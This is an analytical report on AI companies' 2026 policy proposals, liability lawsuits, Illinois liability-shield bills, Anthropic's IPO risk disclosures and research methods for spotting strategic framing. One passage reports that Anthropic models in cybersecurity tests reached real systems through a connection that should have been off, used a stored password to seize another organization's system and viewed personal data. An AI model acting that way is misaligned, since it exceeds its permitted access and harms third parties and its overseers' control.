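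These limits would hurt Google's business somewhat, because it offers its Gemini chatbot to young people and such features keep users coming back. A company that sells artificial companions would lose much more. The paper also proposes the limits only for conversational AI and doesn't propose similar ones for YouTube's video recommendations, where children's attention is worth more to Google. Still, Google proposed more than it needed to, since it could have asked only for parental controls.

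**Energy.** Google has signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge and wants Congress to put its terms into law. The law would then bind Google to its promise to pay for the power and infrastructure its data centers need. Google also asks for faster federal permits for power plants and transmission lines. OpenAI and Anthropic, which also depend on electricity, made similar requests about transmission lines in 2025. That year, Anthropic also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

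Companies may also be unable to build data centers unless they pay for the power. Residents have fought Meta's data centers over electricity and water, and in August Meta announced a $1 billion fund for the communities that host them. The fund looks like the kind of voluntary payment that Maxwell and colleagues say could reduce demand for a stricter law. Google's request goes further because a statute would still bind the company after the protests died down.

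Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI's evaluations would be public, so customers, investors and competitors could read a bad one. Outside assessors would also see the company's internal models. OpenAI limits the potential harm to itself by keeping the release decision, but it could have proposed keeping the findings confidential, as Google did for its audits.

Zuckerberg wants personal AI agents to have a private mode in which not even Meta could see a user's information. Meta makes its money from advertising, which works better the more Meta knows about people. This is a product promise, not a request for a law, so Meta could drop it. His offer to give officials partly trained models would also expose Meta's work earlier than testing them at release would.

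Microsoft's 2023 plan would have required the company to get licenses for its own data centers. As one of the largest operators, it would have had many to license, but it could have spread the cost over more customers than a small operator could.

The second half of Anthropic's framework asks governments to spend money on defenses against biological and cyber attacks. Most of the money would go to other industries, for respirators, better screening of DNA orders, spare parts for power grids and help for small water utilities. A few items, such as AI-assisted software repair and partnerships with biodefense laboratories, could bring in business for AI developers, but the list as a whole would be an inefficient way to increase their sales.

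### When every request has a motive

A determined critic could argue that nearly all of these proposals benefit the companies despite their costs. The critic could say that supporting blocking authority makes Anthropic look cautious, that limits on chatbots for children hurt companion apps more than Google, and that Anthropic's proposed exemption for small firms protects start-ups, some of which are its customers. Each explanation could be true, but the critic would have found one for any proposal.

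It is easy to match a company's policy requests to its products when it sells many of them. Google sells advertising, cloud computing, chatbots and much else, and Meta has social networks, smart glasses, and both open and closed models. If a company has six businesses, and a random request has an independent 30% chance of helping each one, the request will help at least one of them about 88% of the time. With five companies and dozens of requests, a critic will find plenty of matches even if no company chose its requests for profit.

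A company's defenders have the same advantage, since almost every request also has a respectable public reason. Yandle's theory is especially flexible because it expects self-interested and public reasons to appear together. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle was pleased that scholars had used it to explain subjects as different as antitrust and the North American Free Trade Agreement, and a theory that broad can easily fit one more example.

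Writing predictions down before reading the proposals would make the test harder to bias. The critic would have to name the company, the request and the business it should help, and say what result would count against the theory. Ideally, the critic would also name a competitor that should ask for the opposite. The prediction "Leading companies will want protection from distillation and followers will not" would have been correct. Google's complaints about the export rules would have contradicted the prediction "Cloud companies will want strict rules for data centers." Someone who hadn't seen the predictions should then sort all the requests, including the routine ones that critics rarely quote.

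It is too late to do this for the 2026 proposals, but the companies' products will keep changing. If the companies are acting out of self-interest, Meta should defend open models less strongly if it keeps its next leading model closed. Google should become somewhat less enthusiastic about a federal requirement if a competitor's watermark becomes the standard, and Anthropic should worry less about distillation if it falls behind. If the companies sincerely believe in their proposals, none of the three should change its position for those reasons alone.

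## Lawsuits, liability shields and securities filings

An AI company's products help determine who sues it. Most of the lawsuits are about deaths, books and children's data, while the policy proposals concentrate on catastrophes that haven't happened. Companies that sell stock must also tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) what could go wrong, and those warnings cover both kinds of harm.

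### Negligence and product liability

In a negligence case, the people suing have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that its carelessness caused them a loss. A product liability case focuses on the product, and a maker can be liable for building it wrongly, for giving it an unreasonably dangerous design or for failing to warn about a danger. Many states hold the maker of a defective product liable even if it was careful, although courts often judge a design by whether the maker could have chosen a safer one at a reasonable cost.

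Suppose a teenager dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him. His parents could argue that the developer tested the chatbot carelessly, that a safer design would have ended the conversation, or that the developer failed to warn them. The developer could answer that he broke its rules, that something else caused his death, or that the chatbot's words are protected speech. It could also argue that software is a service, to which product liability may not apply.

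Courts have not settled that last question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself, bring product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app. Other courts don't have to follow that decision.

Causation would be harder to prove after a catastrophe. If a terrorist used a model to help make a biological weapon, the developer would blame the terrorist, and the victims would have to show that the attack was foreseeable and that the model made a real difference.

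### Who is suing whom

| Harm | Company | Case | Amount and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and mental health | OpenAI | 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco | Pending on 1 December 2026 |
| Deaths and mental health | Google, with Character.AI | Suits by Garcia and other families | Agreed to settle in January 2026; terms undisclosed |
| Copyright | Anthropic | Authors' class action | Settled for $1.5 billion |
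| Copyright | Anthropic | Two suits by music publishers | Unsettled in mid-2026 |
| Copyright | Meta | Suit by authors including Richard Kadrey | Meta won on the main training claim in June 2025 |
| Copyright | OpenAI and Microsoft | Suit by the New York Times | Filed in December 2023; no settlement found |
| Privacy | OpenAI | Proposed class action over children's data | Filed on 13 October 2026 |
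| Privacy | Meta | Texas suit over facial recognition | Settled for $1.4 billion in 2024 |
| State enforcement | OpenAI | Suits by eight state attorneys general | Filed on 14 October 2026 |
| State enforcement | Meta | State claims over teenagers' use of social media | Settled in August 2026 |

The count of 33 comes from Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The father in that case alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, the families do not yet know whether the law can hold the developer responsible. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three new negligence suits in October. The number of cases is weak evidence of whether OpenAI is less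 careful than its competitors, because ChatGPT has far more users than most chatbots.

Google's proposal comes closest to addressing these deaths, with chatbot rules on self-harm and emotional dependence, but it doesn't specify who should compensate a family if those rules fail. OpenAI's June blueprint leaves youth protection to the states, and Anthropic does the same with child safety. The families can still sue under either approach, but neither makes their cases easier.

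The largest known payment by a frontier developer over its models concerns copyright. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion because it had used pirated books, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that it paid the first $450 million in August 2026 and owes the second installment by September 2027. The music publishers' second suit also alleges that Anthropic took their songs from pirate sites.

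Google and OpenAI want training to count as fair use, but even under such a rule, Anthropic might still have paid its $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The judge in that case had already ruled that training on the books was fair use. Anthropic settled after he refused to excuse its library of pirated copies. The company's June framework doesn't discuss copyright.

The proposals contain less on privacy. OpenAI's blueprint doesn't cover it, and Meta offers only the private mode for AI agents that Zuckerberg has promised. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion over face data it had collected from people's photographs, which shows that a state privacy law can be expensive for a large company.

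The eight attorneys general come from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but shared lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of their accusations resembled the ones Meta had just settled. OpenAI's plan for federal preemption probably wouldn't stop these suits, because it would displace only state laws on frontier safety.

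The lawsuits and the proposals cover different harms partly because legislators can try to prevent a catastrophe, but nobody can sue over one until it happens. It would be unfair to conclude that the companies wrote about catastrophes to distract from these cases. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals would learn almost nothing about the harms people are suing those companies over.

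### OpenAI's requests, from March 2025 to April 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to reward developers that voluntarily let a federal institute review their models. According to Insurance Journal, the reward would be "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on frontier model security. Lehane said companies should be able to avoid "the state stuff" in return. "Liability protections" could mean protection from lawsuits or only from state regulators, and OpenAI's one named example, preemption, was about regulation. Google was clearer that month, proposing that developers not be responsible for other people's misuse of their tools.

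The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over his death. In November 2025, OpenAI responded in court that he had misused ChatGPT, that its terms barred him from using it without a parent's consent, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also cited a clause in its terms that limits its liability. The filing is weak evidence of what OpenAI thinks the law should be, because a defendant risks losing any defense it doesn't raise early.

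SB 3444, an Illinois bill that State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, offers better evidence. It would have protected frontier developers from lawsuits over "critical harms" that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. PPC Land (2026) sets out its terms:

- The harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or cause at least $1 billion in property damage.
- It had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.
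- Before releasing the model, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, from which it could redact trade secrets.
- A developer could also comply by accepting the EU's safety requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.
- The law would lapse if Congress passed overlapping rules.

No outsider had to judge whether the published protocol was adequate. OpenAI would also have had little new work, because it had already met the EU and federal conditions, the same two it had suggested to California in August 2025.

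Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified in favor of the bill, arguing against a patchwork of state requirements. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) quotes her colleague Jamie Radice as saying that OpenAI supported "approaches like this because they focus on what matters most", meaning reducing serious harm. Neither statement, as reported, mentions the liability shield.

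### What a recklessness standard would be worth

Recklessness means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. In a hypothetical case, a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $50 million a year. If courts would hold the developer liable 40% of the time, it can expect to pay $20 million a year, leaving victims with $30 million in expected uncompensated losses. If plaintiffs had to prove recklessness and succeeded only 10% of the time, the developer could expect to pay $5 million, and victims' expected uncompensated losses would rise to $45 million.

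If the developer could remove the risk by spending $15 million a year on better safeguards, doing so would save it money under the ordinary rule. But the safeguards would cost more than the lawsuits under the recklessness rule, even though they would still prevent $50 million a year in expected harm.

Real companies also worry about fines and their reputations, and they can't pay more than they have. A developer worth $1 billion could lose at most $1 billion in the $5 billion disaster. Its expected cost under the ordinary rule would therefore be $4 million, and it wouldn't buy the safeguards either. Lawsuits alone are a poor way to make a small developer careful about a very large risk.

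American law limits what nuclear operators have to pay after an accident. Supporters of a shield can cite that limit, but it doesn't help the case for SB 3444 much. As PPC Land explains, nuclear operators are liable regardless of intent, and they pay into insurance pools, which spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has helped legislators write bills that would increase AI developers' liability, adds that the government regulates reactors closely and that scientists know fairly well how to make them safe. He isn't neutral, but he identifies the main question about any shield, which is what the public gets in exchange. Under SB 3444, the public would have received documents that the companies wrote themselves.

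The shield in SB 3444 would not have ended the suits over individual deaths that OpenAI was fighting. The 33 San Francisco cases combined would be well short of 100 deaths or serious injuries from a single covered event, and a conversation about suicide doesn't involve a weapon of mass destruction.

### Anthropic's opposition and OpenAI's reversal

Anthropic came out against SB 3444 in mid-April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Fortune that a transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). "All" was an exaggeration, given the bill's high threshold. Still, Anthropic was opposing a shield that would have protected it too.

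The sacrifice was probably small, because few people expected the shield to pass. Cunningham himself told Politico it was "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping liability relief. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, an advocacy group, said 90% of people it had polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. A legislator facing voters would notice that number, though most people would probably oppose such an exemption for any industry.

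Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have held developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. That clause resembled the claims in the San Francisco cases. It would have cost OpenAI more than Anthropic, because Anthropic requires its chatbot's users to be adults.

OpenAI abandoned the shield in May. Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had been "silent" on that provision and had backed the bill because it moved toward a consistent national approach. The publication Transformer reported the testimony, and *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduced Transformer's account. OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, which succeeded SB 3261 and later became the Illinois law that requires outside audits.

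Her explanation is partly convincing, because OpenAI had been asking for consistent rules since at least 2025. But the shield was the bill's central provision, and a legislator who heard OpenAI support the bill without objecting to the shield would naturally have assumed that OpenAI wanted it. OpenAI waited about a month, despite considerable criticism, before correcting that impression. There is strong evidence that OpenAI withdrew its support in May, but weaker evidence on whether it had cared about the shield in the first place.

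OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 went further than the change in wording, because the company accepted an audit requirement that SB 3444 lacked. OpenAI did not necessarily accept liability for harm to children. Transformer described SB 315 as addressing catastrophic risk, so the bill seems to omit the earlier clause on children.

The June blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors," but that leaves room for a shield with conditions, like the one in SB 3444. Niedermeyer's testimony names the provision that OpenAI no longer supports, so it is more useful than the blueprint to anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to its position.

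### Anthropic's warnings to investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit before it first sells stock to the public. About 94 of its pages describe risks. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's warning that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. The table compares the main legal and regulatory risks, and a few related ones, with the company's June framework.

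| Risk in the filing | June framework |
|---|---|
| Models take harmful actions on their own | Covered, as loss of control |
| Models help people make biological weapons | Covered |
| Lawsuits over injuries caused by a model's output or by AI agents | Keeps existing state claims |
| Uncertainty over whether AI is a product or a service | Not addressed |
| Damage too large for insurers to cover | Not addressed |
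| Copyright claims over training | Not addressed |
| The dispute with the Pentagon | Not addressed |
| Pauses in training that let competitors pull ahead | Not addressed until Amodei's essays in the autumn |

*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) lists claims for negligence, defective products and failure to warn among the lawsuits Anthropic could face. Anthropic also disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission had sent it a compulsory request that month for information about privacy, consumer protection and product safety. The request is a way to gather evidence and doesn't mean the agency has found a violation.

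Anthropic was blunter about insurance with investors than in its policy proposals. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic incident, and that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could not either. If so, keeping the right to sue, which is the only remedy Anthropic's framework offers victims, would not be enough to compensate them.

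The filing also describes an incident that a developer might not have had to report under Anthropic's proposed framework, because it apparently involved neither an injury nor deception. During cybersecurity tests, four of Anthropic's models reached real computer systems through an internet connection that should have been off. One found a stored password, took control of another organization's system and viewed somebody's personal data. Anthropic told those affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. The FRONTIER Act, which covers any loss of control, probably would have required a report.

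Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training its next model for more than a month to improve security, and that similar pauses could postpone revenue and help competitors. A mandatory limit on the whole industry would remove much of that disadvantage, so Anthropic has a financial reason to want one.

Shareholders in most companies might object to such costly policies. Anthropic tells investors on the filing's cover pages that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This legal status would probably make it harder for a shareholder to win a lawsuit over profits the company gave up for safety.

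### Why a listed risk is not an admission

Securities law gives companies good reason to warn about every risk they can think of. If a registration statement misstates or omits something important, investors can sue, generally without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. They can't win such a case by showing that the company listed too many risks. Specific warnings also help a company defend itself if its optimistic forecasts turn out to be wrong.

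Companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, according to Jay Ritter, an expert on stock offerings at the University of Florida, cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. When Anthropic warns that someone could sue it for negligence, it isn't conceding that it was negligent or even that it expects to be sued. Similarly, on copyright, the company defends its use of training data in good faith while warning that courts haven't authoritatively resolved the question (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*).

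Statements about the past deserve more weight. Federal appeals courts let investors sue Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 for describing a problem as a possibility when it had allegedly already happened. Companies have since been more careful about tenses. Anthropic writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It is stating as fact that they have already been circumvented, and it could be liable if that were false.

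Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft gave shorter and more conventional warnings about AI in their annual reports for 2024. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned that unintended uses of its AI could harm privacy, employment and human rights and lead to lawsuits. Google's June paper also covers employment decisions, but the main new institution it proposes would deal with cyberattacks and weapons. Microsoft warned of liability from biased data, harmful content and new AI laws, although its own 2023 plan would have added to those laws.

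Meta's list for investors included defamation, copyright infringement and privacy, and it cautioned that other people might misuse the models Meta had released openly. In his manifesto, Zuckerberg defends open models but doesn't mention this potential cost or propose who should pay when people misuse them.

A company has to describe risks that matter to its investors. Alphabet could lose its whole chatbot business and still have a very profitable search engine, while Anthropic has no other business. The three older companies' shorter lists therefore don't show that they consider AI safer than Anthropic does.

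OpenAI has no public list to compare because it filed confidentially in June, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. It has moved its stock offering to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Readers could then check how the company describes the San Francisco cases and whether it still hopes for liability protection.

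Securities filings are written for investors, so they are less useful to everyone else. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company says little about the risks to the rest of the public and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover them. Anthropic's proposed risk reports would do part of this, but only for catastrophic risks.

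### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products rather than services under federal law. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue a developer over an unreasonably dangerous design, a missing warning or a broken promise about what the system does. A business using the system would be liable mainly if it had substantially changed or deliberately misused it. States could keep stronger protections.

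The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. This matters to Anthropic, whose contracts include liability caps. In an earlier version of its prospectus, the company warned that these caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over AI agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Agents can work in a customer's systems for days and can delete data or move money, so a single claim could be large.

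None of the five companies appears to have publicly endorsed or opposed the bill. Anthropic's framework is compatible with it, since both would keep state injury claims, but Anthropic hasn't asked for the bill's new federal right to sue. OpenAI's support for "accountability for severe harms" could be consistent with this bill or with a much weaker law. Google's 2025 request is harder to reconcile with the bill, since a design can be defective because the maker should have foreseen how people would misuse it. Microsoft came closest to supporting the idea in 2023, when Smith praised the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which also included private lawsuits.

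The companies have had little reason to take a public position on the bill. Congress has not passed it, and it will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley will need a new Democratic partner if he wants to try again.

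## Methods for detecting strategic framing

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and nobody can check it. Most policy proposals come close to this. Nobody can sue a company for proposing audits and lobbying against them a month later, whereas investors can sue Anthropic over a false statement in its prospectus. Economists and political scientists have several methods for working out how much cheap talk reveals, and researchers have begun to apply a few of them to AI policy.

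### Why stated positions can mislead

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of cheap talk. One party has private information and can say anything about it to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. If the two want different things, the informed party will reveal at most a range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests are, the more the listener can learn.

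Suppose a developer privately knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the developer wants them 10 points looser. If the regulator believed precise numbers, the developer would report a score 10 points too low, and the regulator would soon stop believing it. But the developer can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 70. The regulator would then set strictness at the middle of the reported range, either 35 or 85. A developer with a score of exactly 70 wants a strictness of 60, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference. Developers with lower scores prefer 35 and those with higher scores prefer 85, so none of them gains by lying.

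If the developer wanted rules only 5 points looser, it could credibly distinguish three ranges, but if it wanted them 25 or more points looser, the regulator could learn nothing from the developer's statements.

In the model, companies have a reason to be vague. With the phrase "enforceable consequences", OpenAI tells Congress that it accepts some kind of penalty, but the phrase could describe a fine of $10,000 or $1 billion. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was being strategic, since a company that wanted legislators to choose the amount might have written the same thing.

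Omissions fit a different kind of model, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to work published in 1981 by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. In the simplest version, a skeptical listener assumes the worst about anyone who stays silent, so every speaker with something better to report discloses it. By that reasoning, a legislator could treat Google's silence on penalties as opposition to them. But the reasoning works only if the listener knows that the speaker has something to disclose, and Google may not have decided its position on penalties.

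A developer may publish a policy essay and a prospectus in the same few months. If the two conflict on a fact, the prospectus deserves more weight, because the company can be penalized for misreporting in it. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models a similar situation, in which a speaker combines cheap talk with a second kind of message that carries a penalty for misreporting.

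### What a company wants and what it will accept

A company can be honest about its position and still not reveal what it most wants. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, point out that people in politics anticipate how others will react, so they often ask for the best result they think they can get. Hacker and Pierson call these requests "induced" or "strategic" preferences. A developer that would prefer no audits may propose mild ones because it expects Congress to impose strict ones otherwise.

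Their example is the American welfare state. Before the Great Depression, states made most social policy and worried that companies would leave, so employers could discourage reforms without much lobbying. The Depression moved the decisions to Washington, where that threat was weaker, and Congress passed the Social Security Act. Employers softened parts of the law and adapted to the rest. Someone who read only what they said afterward could easily conclude that they had wanted the law.

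Hacker and Pierson argue that companies have more power over states than over a national government because they can move between states more easily than between countries. AI companies still want federal preemption, probably because moving to another state wouldn't help them much. A state can regulate products sold to its residents wherever the developer has its offices.

They also warn against judging a group's influence by whether it won a particular vote. If a legislature chooses strict audits over very strict ones, companies that oppose audits have won the vote, but their opponents set the options.

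The best evidence of what a company originally wanted comes from before it felt threatened, such as internal documents or its position on a bill that nobody expected to pass. OpenAI disavowed the Illinois liability shield after a month of criticism, so the disavowal is better evidence of what the company would accept than of what it had wanted. A company's behavior after the threat has passed is also evidence. If it supported audits only because of pressure, its support should weaken once the pressure eases.

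### Anthropic's training delay as a costly signal

A company's action is more convincing than a statement if an insincere company would find the action too expensive. Economists call such an action a costly signal. Suppose delaying training would cost a developer $500 million and earn it a reputation for caution worth $300 million. Only a developer that cares about something besides money, such as safety, would accept the delay. If the delay cost $100 million, a developer that cares only about money would accept it too, for the sake of its reputation.

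On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said the company needed the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well it follows people's intentions and values. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

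Anthropic may extend the delay of its next model in January, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

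Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but the rise is poor evidence that the delay cost shareholders nothing. Some investors may have already known about the delay, because Anthropic's prospectus had mentioned a training delay of more than a month. Nolan also reports that rumors had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and investors who believed them might have bought shares.

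The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to pause AI research, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small partly because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay.

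Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research would matter more. Lifland estimates that if the company kept the wait as AI research became automated, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait falls far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

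These estimates measure what the public gains, not what Anthropic gives up. A company could spend a fortune on a useless precaution, and that would still be a costly signal. The strength of the signal depends on what Anthropic's computers and staff did during those six weeks. In a discussion of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time to refine them, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause, which is possible but not something outsiders can rely on.

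Amodei gives another reason to think a precaution may be only a modest net disadvantage to a company. He writes that Anthropic's responsible practices attract recruits, and that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Competitors then become more interested in the practice. This could be good for safety, but easier recruitment can also partly offset the disadvantages of a precaution, which would appeal to a less sincere company too.

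The staff transfers are probably a stronger signal than the delay, because they take experienced people away from building models. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who could report how the company used its hardware and staff during the delay. That would help the public judge what the company gave up by delaying.

Even an expensive delay wouldn't show that Anthropic would accept a government order to stop, because the company decided when to pause and will decide when to resume. If the government had blocking authority, Anthropic would lose that choice.

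### Hand coding

Most studies of policy documents start with people reading and coding them. Researchers first write a codebook that defines each category and gives examples. At least two coders then apply it separately to the same sample. The researchers measure how often the coders agree, rewrite any definitions that caused confusion, and test them on a new sample before coding all the documents.

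Simple agreement can be misleading, because two people who both choose "not mentioned" most of the time will often agree by accident. Researchers therefore use a measure such as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders check ten obligations for four companies, which makes 40 decisions, and agree on 32, or 80%. If each chose "not mentioned" 60% of the time and "mentioned" 40% of the time, they would agree by chance 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. Most researchers would consider that low enough to want to improve the codebook.

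High agreement between coders doesn't make their codes correct. Two careful coders who missed OpenAI's June blueprint would agree, wrongly, that the company had taken no position on blocking authority. Coders can also share a prejudice about a company. Removing its name from the documents helps, although a coder would probably still recognize Google from a mention of SynthID.

### Frames and word counts

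A frame is the aspect of an issue that a text emphasizes. A company could present an audit requirement as a matter of public safety, national competitiveness or cost to small firms, and each frame would lead a reader to judge the requirement differently.

In *Framing in Context* (2015), Klüver, Mahoney and Opper studied how interest groups frame policy proposals when lobbying the European Commission. The general method is to collect submissions on the same proposal, find words that tend to occur together and interpret each cluster as a frame. A cluster with "jobs", "costs" and "growth" would suggest an economic frame. Researchers can then calculate how much of each submission belongs to each cluster, and check whether the frames vary with the kind of group or the officials it is addressing. Klüver, Mahoney and Opper found that they varied with both.

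For AI companies, it would be useful to compare what the same company tells different officials about the same obligation. If a developer stressed safety to one committee and competition with China to another, it would be adapting its frame to the audience. This wouldn't prove that either argument was insincere, because a company may have several good reasons and choose the one its listeners care about. The method also depends on someone to name the clusters, since the word "innovation" could appear in an argument for or against regulation.

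Wordfish, a program that Slapin and Proksch introduced in 2008 to study German party manifestos, uses word counts to place documents on a single scale. It assumes that the number of times document i uses word j follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with this average:

λᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼωᵢ)

The term αᵢ accounts for a document's length, and ψⱼ for how common a word is. The document's position on the scale is ωᵢ, and βⱼ measures how strongly the word separates the two ends of the scale. The program starts with initial guesses for the positions. It then uses the positions to estimate the other terms, uses those terms to improve the positions, and repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

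Suppose the word "patchwork" appears four times on average in documents in the middle of the scale, and its β is 0.5. It should appear about 6.6 times (4 × exp(0.5)) in a document of the same length at position 1, and about 2.4 times in one at −1. A word like "the" should have a β near zero, since it is common at every position.

Wordfish places documents on a scale based on whatever difference best explains their word counts, and the user doesn't choose what that scale measures. With AI companies, it might measure the type of document. Meta's manifesto and Anthropic's framework are such different kinds of document that Wordfish could place them far apart even if the companies agreed about audits. Five companies are also too few to show a reliable pattern. Wordfish would work better on hundreds of responses to the same government consultation.

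### Matching text between drafts and laws

If a sentence from a company's proposal appears in a statute, the company may have influenced the law. A researcher can search for such sentences by splitting the proposal and the statute into short overlapping sequences of words, finding the sequences they share and joining neighboring matches into longer passages. The researcher then removes standard legal phrases, such as "for the purposes of this section", and checks which text came first.

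*Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, used text matching to find more than 10,000 state bills from the previous eight years that were copied almost entirely from model bills written by interest groups and companies. More than 2,100 of them had become law.

Shared wording can also come from a third text. For example, Anthropic's leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act share SB 53's damage threshold, so that match is not evidence that Anthropic influenced the Act. An advocacy group may reuse a company's sentences because it likes them, without being pressured. The method also misses cases where a company persuades a legislator to delete a clause or where someone rewrites borrowed text, which language models now make very easy.

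### Comparing audiences

A researcher can compare what a company told the public about an obligation with what it told legislators, regulators, investors or a court around the same time. The leaked Anthropic draft allowed such a comparison. Ideally, the researcher chooses the obligations beforehand and records every difference, including those where the private position is stricter than the public one.

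Companies often have innocent reasons for telling different audiences different things, since prospectuses and court filings serve legal purposes that policy papers don't. Leaked documents are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to leak a document that embarrasses a company than one that matches its public position.

Companies sometimes convey their positions to the government through other organizations. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) compared American companies' charitable donations with comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees had also commented on a rule, the regulator's discussion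 of the final rule was more similar to the company's comments.

A regulator who received comments from a company and a nonprofit it funds could mistake them for independent opinions. The study therefore gives a good reason to check who funds an AI policy group before treating its support as independent evidence that a company's proposal is sound. It doesn't show that donations bought the nonprofits' views, since companies may give to groups that already agree with them or are about to work on the same subject.

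InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate policy, combines evidence from many sources into one score. Its analysts collect statements from company websites, consultation responses, executives' speeches, financial filings and news reports. They rate each piece of evidence from −2 for opposition to +2 for support and convert the ratings into an overall percentage. They also take into account the positions of the company's trade associations, give a letter grade, and separately measure how actively the company lobbies.

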